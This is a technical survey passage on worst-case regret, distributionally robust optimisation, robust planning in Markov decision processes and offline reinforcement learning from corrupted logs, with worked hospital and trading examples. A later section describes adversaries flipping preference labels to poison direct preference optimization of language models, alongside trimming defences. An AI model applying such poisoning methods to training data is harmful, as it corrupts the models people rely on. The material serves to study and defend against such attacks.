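Maximin is too cautious when the worst world is bad mainly for reasons no policy can change, such as random noise or unavoidable storm damage, and better choices in the other worlds would have gained more. This criticism does not apply if the best attainable value is the same in every world. Maximin and minimax regret may both choose the ordinary policy when the radius of the uncertainty set is small, and both may do worse than that policy when the radius is very large.

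The charge also assumes that missed gains count as losses. Someone who has promised users an average reward of at least 0.65 in the three-response example can't switch to DRRO, which guarantees only 0.59. Without such a promise, someone who trusts the reward model's ranking more than its exact scores has good reason to prefer DRRO to DRO. But they have to explain why hedging is better than always giving the top response. The best reason is that training pushes the policy toward responses the reward model overrates, so the ranking is most likely to be wrong at the top.

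When both robust rules do worse than the ordinary one, as they did in most of the taxi tests, the problem is the ambiguity set. Sanabria's remedy is to include only shifts in the direction of a forecast, provided that the planner chose the forecasting method in advance and it has been accurate on new data. If demand is forecast to fall, the robust choice is then a smaller fleet.

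## Can worst-case regret be computed over many steps?

The comparisons between DRO and DRRO so far involve a single decision. Over many steps, DRO is often much easier to compute than DRRO, because an algorithm can work out worst-case values backwards from the last step. This method doesn't work for worst-case regret in general.

Suppose a hospital sees each patient at most twice. At the first visit it can operate, which ends the treatment, or wait. If it waits, it gives either a new drug or an old drug at the second visit. The hospital has two candidate models of the disease, which predict these recovery rates:

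| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Wait, then new drug | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wait, then old drug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The hospital can maximize the worst-case value by working backward from the second visit. The old drug cures at least 50% of patients and the new one at least 20%, so the hospital would choose the old drug. Waiting is then worth at least 0.5 and operating at least 0.1, so the hospital waits. Comparing the three complete plans gives the same answer.

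The same procedure fails for regret. If the hospital considered only the second visit, it would choose the new drug, which falls short by at most 0.3 (in model 2), while the old drug falls short by up to 0.4 (in model 1). But over the whole plan, the new drug has a worst-case regret of 0.5 and the old drug only 0.4. The operation would have cured 70% of patients in model 2, so it affects which drug is the better choice even though it is no longer available at the second visit. Randomizing doesn't remove the problem. The hospital would give the old drug to 43% of patients if it considered only the second visit, but to 71% if it considered the whole plan.

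### When the worst case separates by step

Working backwards gives the exact worst-case value if the uncertainty is independent across states and actions, a condition also called rectangularity. This means that the true probabilities for one state and action put no limits on those for any other. The worst outcome after the second visit is then the same however the patient got there, and a lower value at that point always lowers the value of the whole plan. The minimum can therefore be computed separately at each step.

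Without independence, the backward calculation can be too pessimistic. Suppose a treatment has two doses, and only the first works in one model while only the second works in the other. A patient who takes both doses benefits from exactly one of them in either model, but the backward calculation assumes that both fail. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) attributes some of the excessive caution of maximin policies to this assumption.

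Independence isn't enough for regret. The operation's success rate doesn't affect the value of a plan that waits, but it does affect that plan's regret, because the best policy for a world depends on every part of that world.

### Early methods and a hardness result

Xu and Mannor proposed minimax regret for Markov decision processes in 2009 as a less conservative objective than worst-case value. They studied problems where only the rewards are uncertain. In 2013, Ahmed and colleagues also allowed uncertain transitions. They represented the uncertainty by a finite sample of complete models, which preserves any connections between states.

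Ahmed and colleagues found the best deterministic policy with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Because the time to solve such a program can grow exponentially with its size, they also proposed an approximation, cumulative expected myopic regret (CEMR). CEMR adds up the differences between each action's immediate cost and the lowest one available in that state. Like CCER, it gains optimal substructure by using only a one-step lookahead.

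That shortcut can favor the wrong plan. Waiting cures nobody at the first visit, so CEMR penalizes it in both models. Operating has a CEMR of zero, even though its regret, 0.8, is the highest among the three plans.

There is probably no fast exact method for the general problem. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the deterministic policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a finite list of models is NP-hard, even if the policy depends only on the current state. The proof encodes a logical formula as a list of models, one for each clause. Each variable becomes a state, where the policy's action sets the variable to true or false. The policy earns 1 in a model if these values satisfy that model's clause, so it can have zero regret in every model only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

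In this construction the best attainable value is 1 in every model, so regret is 1 minus the policy's value. The proof therefore also shows that maximizing the worst-case value over such a list of models is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the connections between states within each model, not only from the use of regret.

### A Bellman equation for regret

For a single known world, Rigter and colleagues show that regret does obey a Bellman equation. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best attainable value from state $s$. The *gap* of an action is the loss from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

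$$g(s,a)=V^*(s)-\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

The regret of a policy is the expected sum of the gaps along its path:

$$\mathrm{reg}^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[g(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{reg}^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

Rigter and colleagues write this in terms of costs, for tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. In model 2 of the hospital example, waiting has a gap of $0.7-0.5=0.2$, and then giving the new drug has a gap of $0.5-0.2=0.3$. The gaps add up to 0.5, the regret of that plan in model 2.

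With several candidate worlds, the algorithm works backwards and lets an adversary choose a world $q$ at every step:

$$\mathrm{reg}(s)=\min_a\max_q\Big[g_q(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_q(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{reg}(s')\Big].$$

Rigter and colleagues say that this exactly minimizes worst-case regret when the uncertainty is independent. They argue that when an adversary picks the probabilities separately for each state and action, the combined world is already in the set. That is correct, but the algorithm calculates each gap with the best values of the world the adversary chose for that step, not those of the combined world.

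The hospital example shows that the claim of exactness is too strong. The algorithm gives the old drug a regret of 0.6, adding the gap of 0.2 for waiting in model 2 to the drug's gap of 0.4 in model 1. No single world contains both losses, because one requires the new drug to fail and the other requires it to succeed. The algorithm gives the new drug $0.2+0.3=0.5$ and therefore selects it, although the old drug's true worst-case regret is only 0.4. The numbers are the same if the success rates of the operation and the new drug are independent, so that all four combinations are possible.

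The algorithm's answer is still useful, because the regret it calculates is never below the policy's true worst-case regret. Rigter and colleagues also limit how far above it can be. For a policy that needs at most $H$ steps on average to reach the goal, the excess is at most

$$\big(\delta_C+2\delta_V+2\delta_T C_{\max}H\big)H.$$

$\delta_C$, $\delta_V$ and $\delta_T$ are the largest differences between worlds in, respectively, an action's immediate cost, a state's best attainable cost and the transition probabilities (measured by total variation distance). $C_{\max}$ is the largest immediate cost. The bound is derived for connected uncertainties, but $\delta_V$ can also be nonzero when the uncertainties are independent.

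### Making the adversary commit

To tighten the bound, Rigter and colleagues let the policy plan $n$ steps at a time and require the adversary to keep the same world throughout those steps. They call each plan an *option*. With $n=2$, one option covers the whole hospital problem, and the algorithm correctly selects the old drug. Doubling or tripling $n$ never raises the smallest bound the algorithm finds. However, every update then requires solving a mixed-integer program, whose size grows with the number of states reachable in $n$ steps.

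They tested the method on three kinds of problem, all with connected uncertainties, so the tests provide no evidence about the claim of exactness. In one, an underwater glider had to cross part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time of day, and the 12 candidate worlds were hourly forecasts of the currents. In another, a doctor chose among three treatments each day for a patient with 20 possible levels of health, and 15 sampled models described how different patients might respond.

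On 250 versions of the medical problem, the average regret score fell from 0.60 with one-step options to 0.54 with two steps and 0.50 with three, where 1 is the score of the worst method on each problem. CEMR scored about 0.9. The new method's average computing time rose from 5 to 78 seconds as the options grew longer. The mixed-integer program of Ahmed and colleagues did well on the smaller problems but could not solve the medical ones within ten minutes. With longer options, the new method also beat the mixed-integer program on problems where both could finish, because a policy within an option can depend on the time step as well as the state.

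### Preparing more than one policy

Sometimes the decision-maker learns which world is true shortly before acting, but too late to prepare a new policy. A rescue team may get an on-site assessment of a disaster area, for example, but it can only use plans it has already practised. For this situation, Lutz and colleagues, in their paper of August 2026, choose $k$ policies that minimize

$$\max_q\;\min_{i\le k}\big[V_q^*-V_q(\pi_i)\big],$$

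where $V_q^*$ is the best attainable value in world $q$. With $k=2$, the hospital would prepare "operate" and "wait, then new drug", which reduces its regret from 0.4 to zero. The old drug, the best choice for a hospital with only one plan, is not in the set at all.

Their algorithm, KAPS, combines two searches. An outer search divides the worlds into $k$ groups, and an inner search looks for the best policy for each group by fixing or forbidding one action at a time. After each restriction, KAPS solves every world in the group separately, which is quick. If the regret in any world already exceeds that of the best complete solution found so far, no policy under these restrictions can do better, so KAPS discards all policies that obey them. With enough time, it finds the exact optimum among deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

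Lutz and colleagues first compared KAPS with older methods on 13 problems with $k=1$ and a limit of five minutes. KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 of them, sometimes tied with other methods, and came within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, compared with three for the mixed-integer program. On a taxi problem, the three-step method of Rigter and colleagues had a regret of 38.9, compared with 12.5 for KAPS. A simple rule that solves each world separately and keeps the best of those policies also did better than the three-step method, with a regret of 21.3. But the comparison didn't allow policies to depend on the time step, and allowing this had helped Rigter and colleagues' method in their own tests.

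Adding a second policy eliminated regret in a power-management problem and in a game with seven possible layouts of holes in the ice, and it reduced regret substantially in the other problems. In a maintenance problem with $k=2$, KAPS proved its answers optimal within about 100 seconds for up to 501 states or 100 worlds.

These gains depend on learning the true world before acting. Lutz and colleagues exclude policies with memory because one such policy could work out the true world from what happens, change its behaviour, and so replace several.

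### Learning the world while acting

A policy with memory can reduce regret even if the true world is never revealed. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity*, study this in linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance, and the costs are quadratic. The controller knows the dynamics, but it knows only that the mean and covariance of the disturbances lie within a fixed distance of some estimates. Every disturbance comes from the same unknown distribution, which links the uncertainty across steps, so ordinary dynamic programming can't be used.

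The problem is still tractable because the best policy depends on the unknown distribution in a very simple way. If the mean disturbance $\mu$ were known, the best action at time $t$ would be $K_tx_t+H_t\mu$, where $x_t$ is the state and the matrices $K_t$ and $H_t$ don't depend on the disturbances. Adding up the one-step gaps gives the regret of any policy with actions $u_t$:

$$R(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\,\big\|u_t-K_tx_t-H_t\mu\big\|^2_{M_t}.$$

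The matrix $M_t$ weights errors by their effect on cost. Minimizing regret therefore means predicting $H_t\mu$ from the disturbances so far.

Fiechtner and Blanchet consider *affine* policies, whose actions are a constant plus a linear function of past disturbances. The best affine policy adds $\Lambda_t(\bar w_t-\hat\mu)$ to the ordinary action, where $\bar w_t$ is the average disturbance so far and $\hat\mu$ is the original estimate of the mean. Solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem with constraints on matrices, gives the exact best $\Lambda_t$.

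If there is only one kind of disturbance and its variance $\sigma^2$ is known, the formula for the regret gives

$$\Lambda_t=H_t\,\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2/t},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest possible error in $\hat\mu$. With $\delta=0.10$ and $\sigma=0.12$, the controller makes 41% of the full correction after one observation and 87% after ten. With only one step there is nothing to learn from, and the ordinary action minimizes worst-case regret, as in the static quadratic problems.

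Old observations become less informative when the distribution changes. *Regret-Optimal Linear-Quadratic Control under Distributional Drift* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) allows the mean and covariance to change over time. One budget limits how much they can move from step to step, and another limits how far and for how long they can stay away from their estimates. The best affine policy can now give each past disturbance its own weight, and a semidefinite program again finds the weights exactly.

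Both papers test their controllers on selling a million shares, worth $100 million, in 20 trades. The disturbances are changes in the share price. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Controller | Cost if the estimates are right | Worst-case cost, fixed distribution | Worst-case regret, fixed distribution | Worst-case regret, drifting distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.11 | 0.26 | 1.39 | 2.15 |
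| DRO for a fixed distribution | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.54 | – |
| DRRO for a fixed distribution | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 2.26 |
| DRRO for a drifting distribution | 0.24 | – | 0.82 | 1.02 |

With a fixed distribution, DRRO's worst-case regret is 1.10 lower than DRO's, but its worst-case cost is 0.37 higher. The better choice depends on the seller's aims. The controllers could buy shares and take short positions, so regret includes the profit that a trader who knew the price trend could have made. DRO ignored price changes and followed a fixed schedule, which suits a seller who only wants to limit the cost of the sale.

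DRRO designed for a fixed distribution does worse than the ordinary controller when the distribution can drift, with a worst-case regret of 2.26 against 2.15. It gives old and new price changes equal weight, so it keeps correcting for trends that have ended. Designing it for drift cuts the worst-case regret to 1.02, but nearly doubles the regret when the distribution is fixed.

In this setting, DRRO is also easier to solve exactly than DRO. The ambiguity set is symmetric around the estimated mean, so the best regret policy has no constant correction, and the search for the worst-case means has no linear term to complicate it. In DRO that term generally remains, and with two budgets its semidefinite program may give only a bound. For static losses with kinks, however, DRRO was harder to solve than DRO.

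### Worst-case regret from a fixed log

All of these methods start from a given set of worlds. With a fixed log, the learner has to construct the set first. Jiang and Xie describe a natural choice, $\mathcal{P}_D$, which contains every transition model in some class that explains the logged transitions almost as well as the best-fitting model does. With a suitable threshold for "almost", the set contains the true model with high probability. Pessimism then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set. The alternative is to minimize worst-case regret over the same set:

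$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_D}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V_P(\pi')-V_P(\pi)\Big].$$

In most of reinforcement learning, maximizing value and minimizing regret are the same thing. In robust offline learning they can differ. Jiang and Xie treat the choice between them as a matter of preference and give an example with two actions.

Suppose we can infer from the log that the first action is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.8. A pessimistic learner chooses the first. Under the regret rule the two actions tie, because each could be worth up to 0.4 less than the other. Choosing between them with a coin toss halves the worst-case regret to 0.2.

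The difference matters most for actions the log doesn't contain. Suppose one drug has a known recovery rate of 0.4 and the log has no records of a second drug, whose rate could be anything from 0 to 1. A pessimistic learner gives everyone the first drug. If that drug is the better one, the learner loses nothing, which fits pessimism's guarantee that good coverage of the best policy is enough. A regret minimizer that can't randomize gives everyone the second drug, because its regret could reach 0.6 with the first drug but only 0.4 with the second. If the second drug turns out to be useless, nobody recovers, even though the log covered the best policy perfectly. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore requires more than good coverage of the best policy, as DRRO does for language models.

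A defender of regret can answer that pessimism's guarantee holds only if the log covers the best policy, which can't be confirmed from the log. If the second drug cures everyone, pessimism loses 0.6 on every patient. But in medicine, few people would accept this as a reason to give every patient an untested drug.

Regret is also harder to compute. Finding the most pessimistic policy exactly can be intractable too, but Jiang and Xie describe an algorithm, PSPI, that avoids searching through every policy. In each round, it finds the lowest-scoring Q-function consistent with the log for the current policy, then increases the probability of actions that have high values under that function. It outputs a mixture of the policies from all rounds. The calculation is efficient when the Q-functions are linear in known features, but hard to implement faithfully with neural networks.

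Computing worst-case regret also requires searching over rival policies, which already complicates single decisions. If the rival were fixed, this would be relative pessimism, but the best rival changes from model to model.

Jiang and Xie name no practical algorithm that minimizes worst-case regret over all models consistent with a log. For a problem with few states, an analyst could sample models from $\mathcal{P}_D$ and give them to KAPS or to Rigter and colleagues' method, since both accept a finite list of models. The result would depend on the sample, because a policy may have much more regret in a model that was not sampled. For large problems, Rigter and colleagues leave function approximation to future work. The semidefinite programs can be solved in milliseconds for up to four assets, but they assume known dynamics, which the learner has to estimate from the log in most offline problems.

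## What can be guaranteed when the logged data are corrupted?

The methods described so far assume that the log accurately records some earlier environment. If an adversary has altered part of the log, even this assumption fails. The learner sees only the altered data, but the policy will run in the uncorrupted environment, where the hospital's drugs work as they always did.

Researchers measure corruption in two ways. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets an adversary inspect the log and replace up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of its records with anything. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) limits the total corruption level $\zeta$. This is the sum, over all records, of how far the corruption moves the expected reward plus the value of the next state.

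The parameter $\epsilon$ is the fraction of records altered, regardless of how much each one changes. The parameter $\zeta$ is the total size of the changes, so a hundred changes of 0.01 add as much to it as one change of 1. If no change can exceed 1, altering a fraction $\epsilon$ of $n$ one-step records gives a $\zeta$ of at most $\epsilon n$.

Under either measure, the goal is to limit

$$\max_{\text{corruption}}\big[V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\big],$$

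where $\hat\pi$ is the policy learned from the corrupted log, $\pi^\star$ is the best policy, and both values are for the clean world. Several clean worlds could lie behind the same corrupted log, so a guarantee that holds for all of them limits worst-case regret in Savage's sense.

### How 5% of the records can reverse a choice

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of similar patients. Drug A appears in 900 of them, with 450 recoveries, and drug B in 100, with 75 recoveries. The hospital knows that an adversary may have altered up to 5% of the records. Ignoring sampling error, two possible histories are:

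| History | True rate for A | True rate for B | Better drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the log | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |
| An adversary relabelled 50 of B's failures as recoveries | 0.50 | 0.25 | A |

The two histories produce the same log, so whichever drug the hospital picks, it loses 0.25 in one of them. A log a thousand times larger with the same proportions would not reduce this loss. Better coverage would help. If each drug had 500 records, altering 50 records could change the difference between the drugs by at most 0.10, and B would be the better drug in every possible history.

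The maximin and minimax regret rules give different answers for this log. The adversary might also have hidden some of B's recoveries, so B's true advantage over A could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.53. The maximin rule selects A because A's recovery rate is at least 0.44, compared with 0.25 for B. The minimax regret rule selects B because B's regret is at most 0.25, compared with 0.53 for A.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar example to show that the learner needs to know $\epsilon$ when the log covers only some policies well. An algorithm that finds the best policy from any large clean log must choose B here, since the log may be clean, so it fails if the second history is the true one. If B made up only 5% of the records, the adversary could invent all of B's results and make the drug appear to cure everyone even if it cures nobody.

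### Robust regression and the error that remains

For problems with many steps, Zhang and colleagues adapt value iteration. At each step, their algorithm predicts the reward plus the next state's value from $d$ features. It replaces ordinary least squares with a regression method that tolerates arbitrary corruption in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records.

The strongest guarantee requires *uniform coverage*, which means that the log varies enough in every direction of the feature space. The number $\xi$ measures the variation in the least-covered direction. When each state-action pair has its own feature, $\xi$ is the rarest pair's share of the log. With unlimited data, regret is still at most of the order of

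$$\frac{(\sigma+H)H^2}{\xi}\,\epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The ratio $\epsilon/\xi$ is the share of the rarest pair's records that the adversary can replace, which is a half in the hospital's log. The algorithm doesn't need to know $\epsilon$ in this case, but the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\xi$.

No algorithm can remove this error entirely. Among $d$ state-action pairs, at least one makes up no more than $1/d$ of the log. An adversary who uses the whole corruption budget on that pair can replace a fraction $d\epsilon$ of its records and shift its average reward by $d\epsilon$. If another action's reward lies halfway between the true and false averages, the learner cannot determine which action is better, and whichever it chooses, it loses $d\epsilon/2$ per step in one of the two possible cases.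 With 20 pairs and $\epsilon=0.01$, the adversary controls a fifth of the rarest pair's records, and the loss is 0.1 per step.

Over $H$ steps, a loss on the order of $dH\epsilon$ is unavoidable, even if the adversary alters only rewards and the learner can choose how to collect the data. Estimating a single average is easier because the adversary has no rare case to concentrate on.

When the log covers only one good policy, Zhang and colleagues add a pessimism penalty that includes $\epsilon$, the fraction of records an adversary alters. The remaining error is then proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa\epsilon}$ instead of $\epsilon$, where $\kappa$ measures how poorly the log covers that policy. If the adversary alters 1% of the records, $\sqrt\epsilon$ is 0.1, ten times $\epsilon$.

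The dependence on $d$ is a serious problem for models with thousands of features. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bound can depend on the number of relevant features instead, even if the log has fewer records than features. The method avoids a separate penalty for each state-action pair, because such penalties become far too large when the relevant features are unknown. With limited coverage, the paper's most accurate regression method has a squared error of order $\epsilon$ but is intractable in general, while a fast alternative has a squared error of order $\sqrt\epsilon$.

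### Giving uncertain records less weight

Ye and colleagues reduce the influence of records that have few others like them. They fit the value function by least squares, with a weight of $1/\sigma_i^2$ on record $i$, where

$$\sigma_i^2=\max\left(1,\frac{u_i}{\alpha}\right).$$

The uncertainty $u_i$ is large when functions that nearly agree on the rest of the log can differ on record $i$. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the weights of more records. Because $u_i$ depends on the weights, the algorithm starts with equal weights and updates them until they settle.

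In the hospital example, weighting changes the pessimistic penalty but not B's average, because all records of B get the same weight. Ignoring constants and sampling error, the formulas of Ye and colleagues give a penalty of $\sqrt{\zeta/n_a}$ without weighting and $\zeta/n_a$ with it, where $n_a$ is the number of records for the action. With $\zeta=50$, weighting cuts the penalty for A from 0.24 to 0.06 and the penalty for B from 0.71 to 0.50. The new penalties equal the amounts by which the adversary could have moved each average. In larger models, weighting also changes the fit, because it gives rare records less influence.

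Corruption then adds to the usual regret a term of the order of

$$\frac{\zeta}{n\,C},$$

where $n$ is now the number of logged sequences and $C$ measures how well the log explores the space of possible value functions. In linear problems with good exploration, $C$ is about $1/d$ and the term is $d\zeta/n$. Ye and colleagues adapt Zhang and colleagues' argument to prove that no algorithm can do better than this order. The term vanishes with more data if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $n$, but remains if the adversary alters a fixed fraction of the records.

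This match with the lower bound requires the log to cover every direction well, which is close to uniform coverage. If the log covers only the best policy, the bound contains a coefficient that depends on the weights, which makes it harder to interpret. The theory also assumes that the learner knows $\zeta$. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ instead, which is difficult without trying out the policy. Setting $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ avoids the tuning, but it suits only corruption levels up to about $\sqrt n$. For a million records, that is a total change of about 1,000, or 0.1% of the log if each altered record changes by 1.

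### Corrupted preferences

Logs of human preferences don't contain rewards, only comparisons between responses or sequences. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* that Ye and colleagues' measure of corruption doesn't apply to such logs. They instead measure corruption as the fraction $\epsilon$ of records that are corrupted.

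They study several agents whose rewards depend on one another's actions, and measure how much the agents could gain in total if each changed its policy alone. For a single agent, this is ordinary regret. The error from corruption is nearly proportional to $\epsilon$ under uniform coverage and to $\sqrt\epsilon$ under weaker coverage, much as with logged rewards. But the log must also cover the differences between the sequences that people compared. If both sequences in every pair share some feature, the comparisons contain no information about its value. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) adds that the lower bounds for corrupted rewards can be adapted to preferences, so some error is still unavoidable.

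*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an adversary who swaps the winner and loser in up to $K$ of $N$ pairs of responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a simplified class of models, swapping a pair changes that pair's training gradient by a fixed amount $s_i$, which depends on how different the two responses are. The defender can calculate $s_i$ before training, without knowing which labels are false. One defence, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$, and a softer version reduces their weight.

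Trimming has a cost of its own, because the removed pairs may be genuine and unlike the rest. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest value, the total error in the average gradient is at most

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}+K s_{(K+1)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

The first fraction bounds the bias from trimming, and the second bounds the effect of the swaps that remain after trimming. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have an $s_i$ of 1, the rest have 0.2, and $K=50$. The bound is then $0.060+0.011=0.071$. Without any defence, the adversary could change the gradient by at most 0.050, so the bound alone doesn't show that trimming helps. This is true for any $s_i$, because the first fraction always includes the undefended maximum. Trimming has a better guarantee only if its actual bias is well below the bound, as it would be if the removed pairs resembled the others.

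### Experiments by type of corruption

Most experiments alter 30% of a log from simulated robots and then test the learned policy in the clean simulator. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Random corruption adds noise to the records. Adversarial corruption of states replaces each chosen state with a nearby one that has a low value under a previously trained value function.

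*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on three robots. EDAC is a pessimistic method that uses many Q-functions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) imitates the logged actions, giving more weight to those that seem better than average. The table lists the average score under random corruption first, then the score under adversarial corruption. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

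| Corrupted part | Plain imitation | EDAC | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 22 / 23 | 1 / 12 | 34 / 34 | 39 / 52 |
| Actions | 26 / 12 | 77 / 33 | 63 / 31 | 73 / 54 |
| Rewards | 24 / 24 | 15 / 40 | 59 / 58 | 71 / 65 |
| Transitions | 24 / 24 | 1 / 1 | 19 / 9 | 58 / 54 |

False transitions did the most damage to EDAC and IQL. They produce a few very large errors in the Q-function's training targets, which dominate the fit when squared. Robust IQL uses the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors. With a threshold of 1, an error of 10 contributes 9.5 instead of 50. Plain imitation ignores rewards and next states, so corrupting them has no effect on it, but its scores are low anyway.

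These scores are a weak test of the theoretical guarantees, because the guarantees cover the worst possible corruption. EDAC did better under the adversarial reward attack than under random noise, so the adversarial attack was not the worst possible one for EDAC.

Later work found that the ranking of methods changes when data are scarce. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, kept only 1% or 10% of the larger logs. A practical version of Ye and colleagues' weighting had doubled the average return of a similar unweighted method on full logs, but it scored only 3.5 on the reduced logs under random corruption. Under the same corruption, robust IQL scored 29, less than plain imitation at 31. Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the preceding sequence, scored 45, and a robust version scored 58.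 Adversarial changes to actions hurt the ordinary Decision Transformer most, because it learns to predict actions. It scored 22 under that attack, compared with 48 when states were attacked and 55 when rewards were.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, deleted every corrupted record and found that existing methods still did not regain their original performance, especially with small logs. They attribute this to the gaps that deletion leaves in the sequences. Their method instead uses one diffusion model to detect corrupted records and another to repair them. When states were randomly corrupted, repairing the data raised Decision Transformer's average score from 45 to 58 and IQL's from 25 to 37.

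In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), the success rate of ordinary training on kitchen tasks fell by 10.0 percentage points when sequences were cut short, 5.6 when labels were noisy, and 17.8 when corruptions were combined. Giving less weight to records whose outcomes didn't clearly match their actions reduced these drops to 5.2, 3.0 and 9.8 points. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20% to 40% of the actions during data collection with random ones, and the best method depended on the task and the amount of corruption. If the robots carried out those random actions, the records were accurate, and the experiment tested a poor behaviour policy rather than false data.

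### Does an ambiguity set already cover corruption?

If an adversary replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records, the total variation distance between the clean and corrupted logs is at most $\epsilon$. The set of distributions within $\epsilon$ of the whole corrupted log therefore contains the clean one, and a policy's worst-case value over that set is a lower bound on its true value, apart from sampling error.

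The guarantee can fail if the analyst draws a separate set around each action's outcomes, as is common for ordinary shifts. In the hospital's log, a radius of 0.05 for each drug gives floors of 0.45 for A and 0.70 for B, but B's true rate could be 0.25. Raising both radii to 0.5 corrects B's floor but lowers A's to zero, so the maximin rule still chooses B. The radius for each drug must be $\epsilon$ divided by that drug's share of the log, which gives 0.056 for A and 0.5 for B.

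The type of uncertainty set matters too. If the adversary has relabelled all of B's failures as recoveries, no Kullback-Leibler set around the logged data, however large, contains a distribution in which B ever fails.

An uncertainty set can contain the true distribution and still give a needlessly loose bound. Suppose a drug's true reward is always 1, and an adversary replaces five of its 100 records with rewards of −10. The average falls to 0.45. DRO with a total variation radius of 0.05 allows for the bad results being twice as common, which lowers the worst-case average to −0.10. A method that discards the five most extreme records recovers the true value of 1. DRO protects against rare bad outcomes becoming more common, whereas robust regression allows for the possibility that the records of them are false. Discarding those records would be dangerous if they described real side effects.

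None of these experiments compares DRO with a corruption-robust method on the same corrupted log. In the closest experiments, Xu and colleagues trained policies on corrupted logs and then also altered what the policies observed. RORL, which protects against altered observations but assumes a clean log, failed on these tasks. This shows that one kind of robustness doesn't guarantee another, but the experiments didn't test ambiguity sets.

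A hospital may face both problems at once. If corruption can move the log by $\epsilon$ and the new population can differ from the old one by $\delta$, a total variation set needs a radius of up to $\epsilon+\delta$. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a harder combination, in which the environment also changes in response to the deployed policy. It is useful to keep $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ separate because different evidence can reduce each one. Checking B's 100 records against the original charts could remove most of the doubt about corruption, but it would not show how the next hospital's patients will respond.

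## What the attack experiments show

Belaire and colleagues tested whether penalizing the loss from an attack protects a policy better than maximizing its worst-case value or keeping its actions stable under small input changes. Their later paper uses driving simulators, Atari games and four simulated robots from the standard MuJoCo set. For each method, they trained five policies from different random starts and tested each for 50 episodes.

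One-step attackers search for the most harmful observation at the current step, without accounting for later steps. Long-horizon attackers optimize over a whole run. The strongest of these is trained against the finished policy for 500 episodes.

The table shows average scores on the robots with no attack, under a one-step gradient attack, and under the learned long-horizon attacker. RADIAL keeps actions stable, WocaR raises an estimate of worst-case value, and RAD is the 2024 method based on CCER. A2B and A3B minimize C-ACoE with different guesses about the true state.

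| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 4,128 / 128 / 167 | 5,002 / 730 / 427 | 5,794 / −27 / −388 | 5,620 / 1,844 / −121 |
| RADIAL | 3,737 / 3,070 / 2,288 | 5,251 / 3,480 / 3,703 | 4,724 / 3,911 / 3,441 | 5,841 / 3,821 / 2,567 |
| WocaR | 3,136 / 2,647 / 2,387 | 4,594 / 3,944 / 3,895 | 5,220 / 3,475 / 4,148 | 5,421 / 4,004 / 2,779 |
| RAD | 3,473 / 3,110 / 2,403 | 4,743 / 4,136 / 3,864 | 4,426 / 4,022 / 4,233 | 4,780 / 3,921 / 2,756 |
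| A2B | 3,710 / 3,299 / 2,441 | 4,760 / 4,708 / 3,997 | 5,192 / 4,722 / 4,393 | 5,511 / 4,102 / 2,821 |
| A3B | 3,766 / 3,465 / 2,580 | 5,341 / 5,292 / 4,931 | 5,538 / 5,110 / 4,478 | 5,580 / 4,418 / 3,205 |
| Protected, no adaptation | 3,573 / 2,215 / 2,210 | 5,019 / 3,613 / 4,480 | 4,777 / 3,997 / 2,331 | 4,620 / 4,368 / 3,103 |
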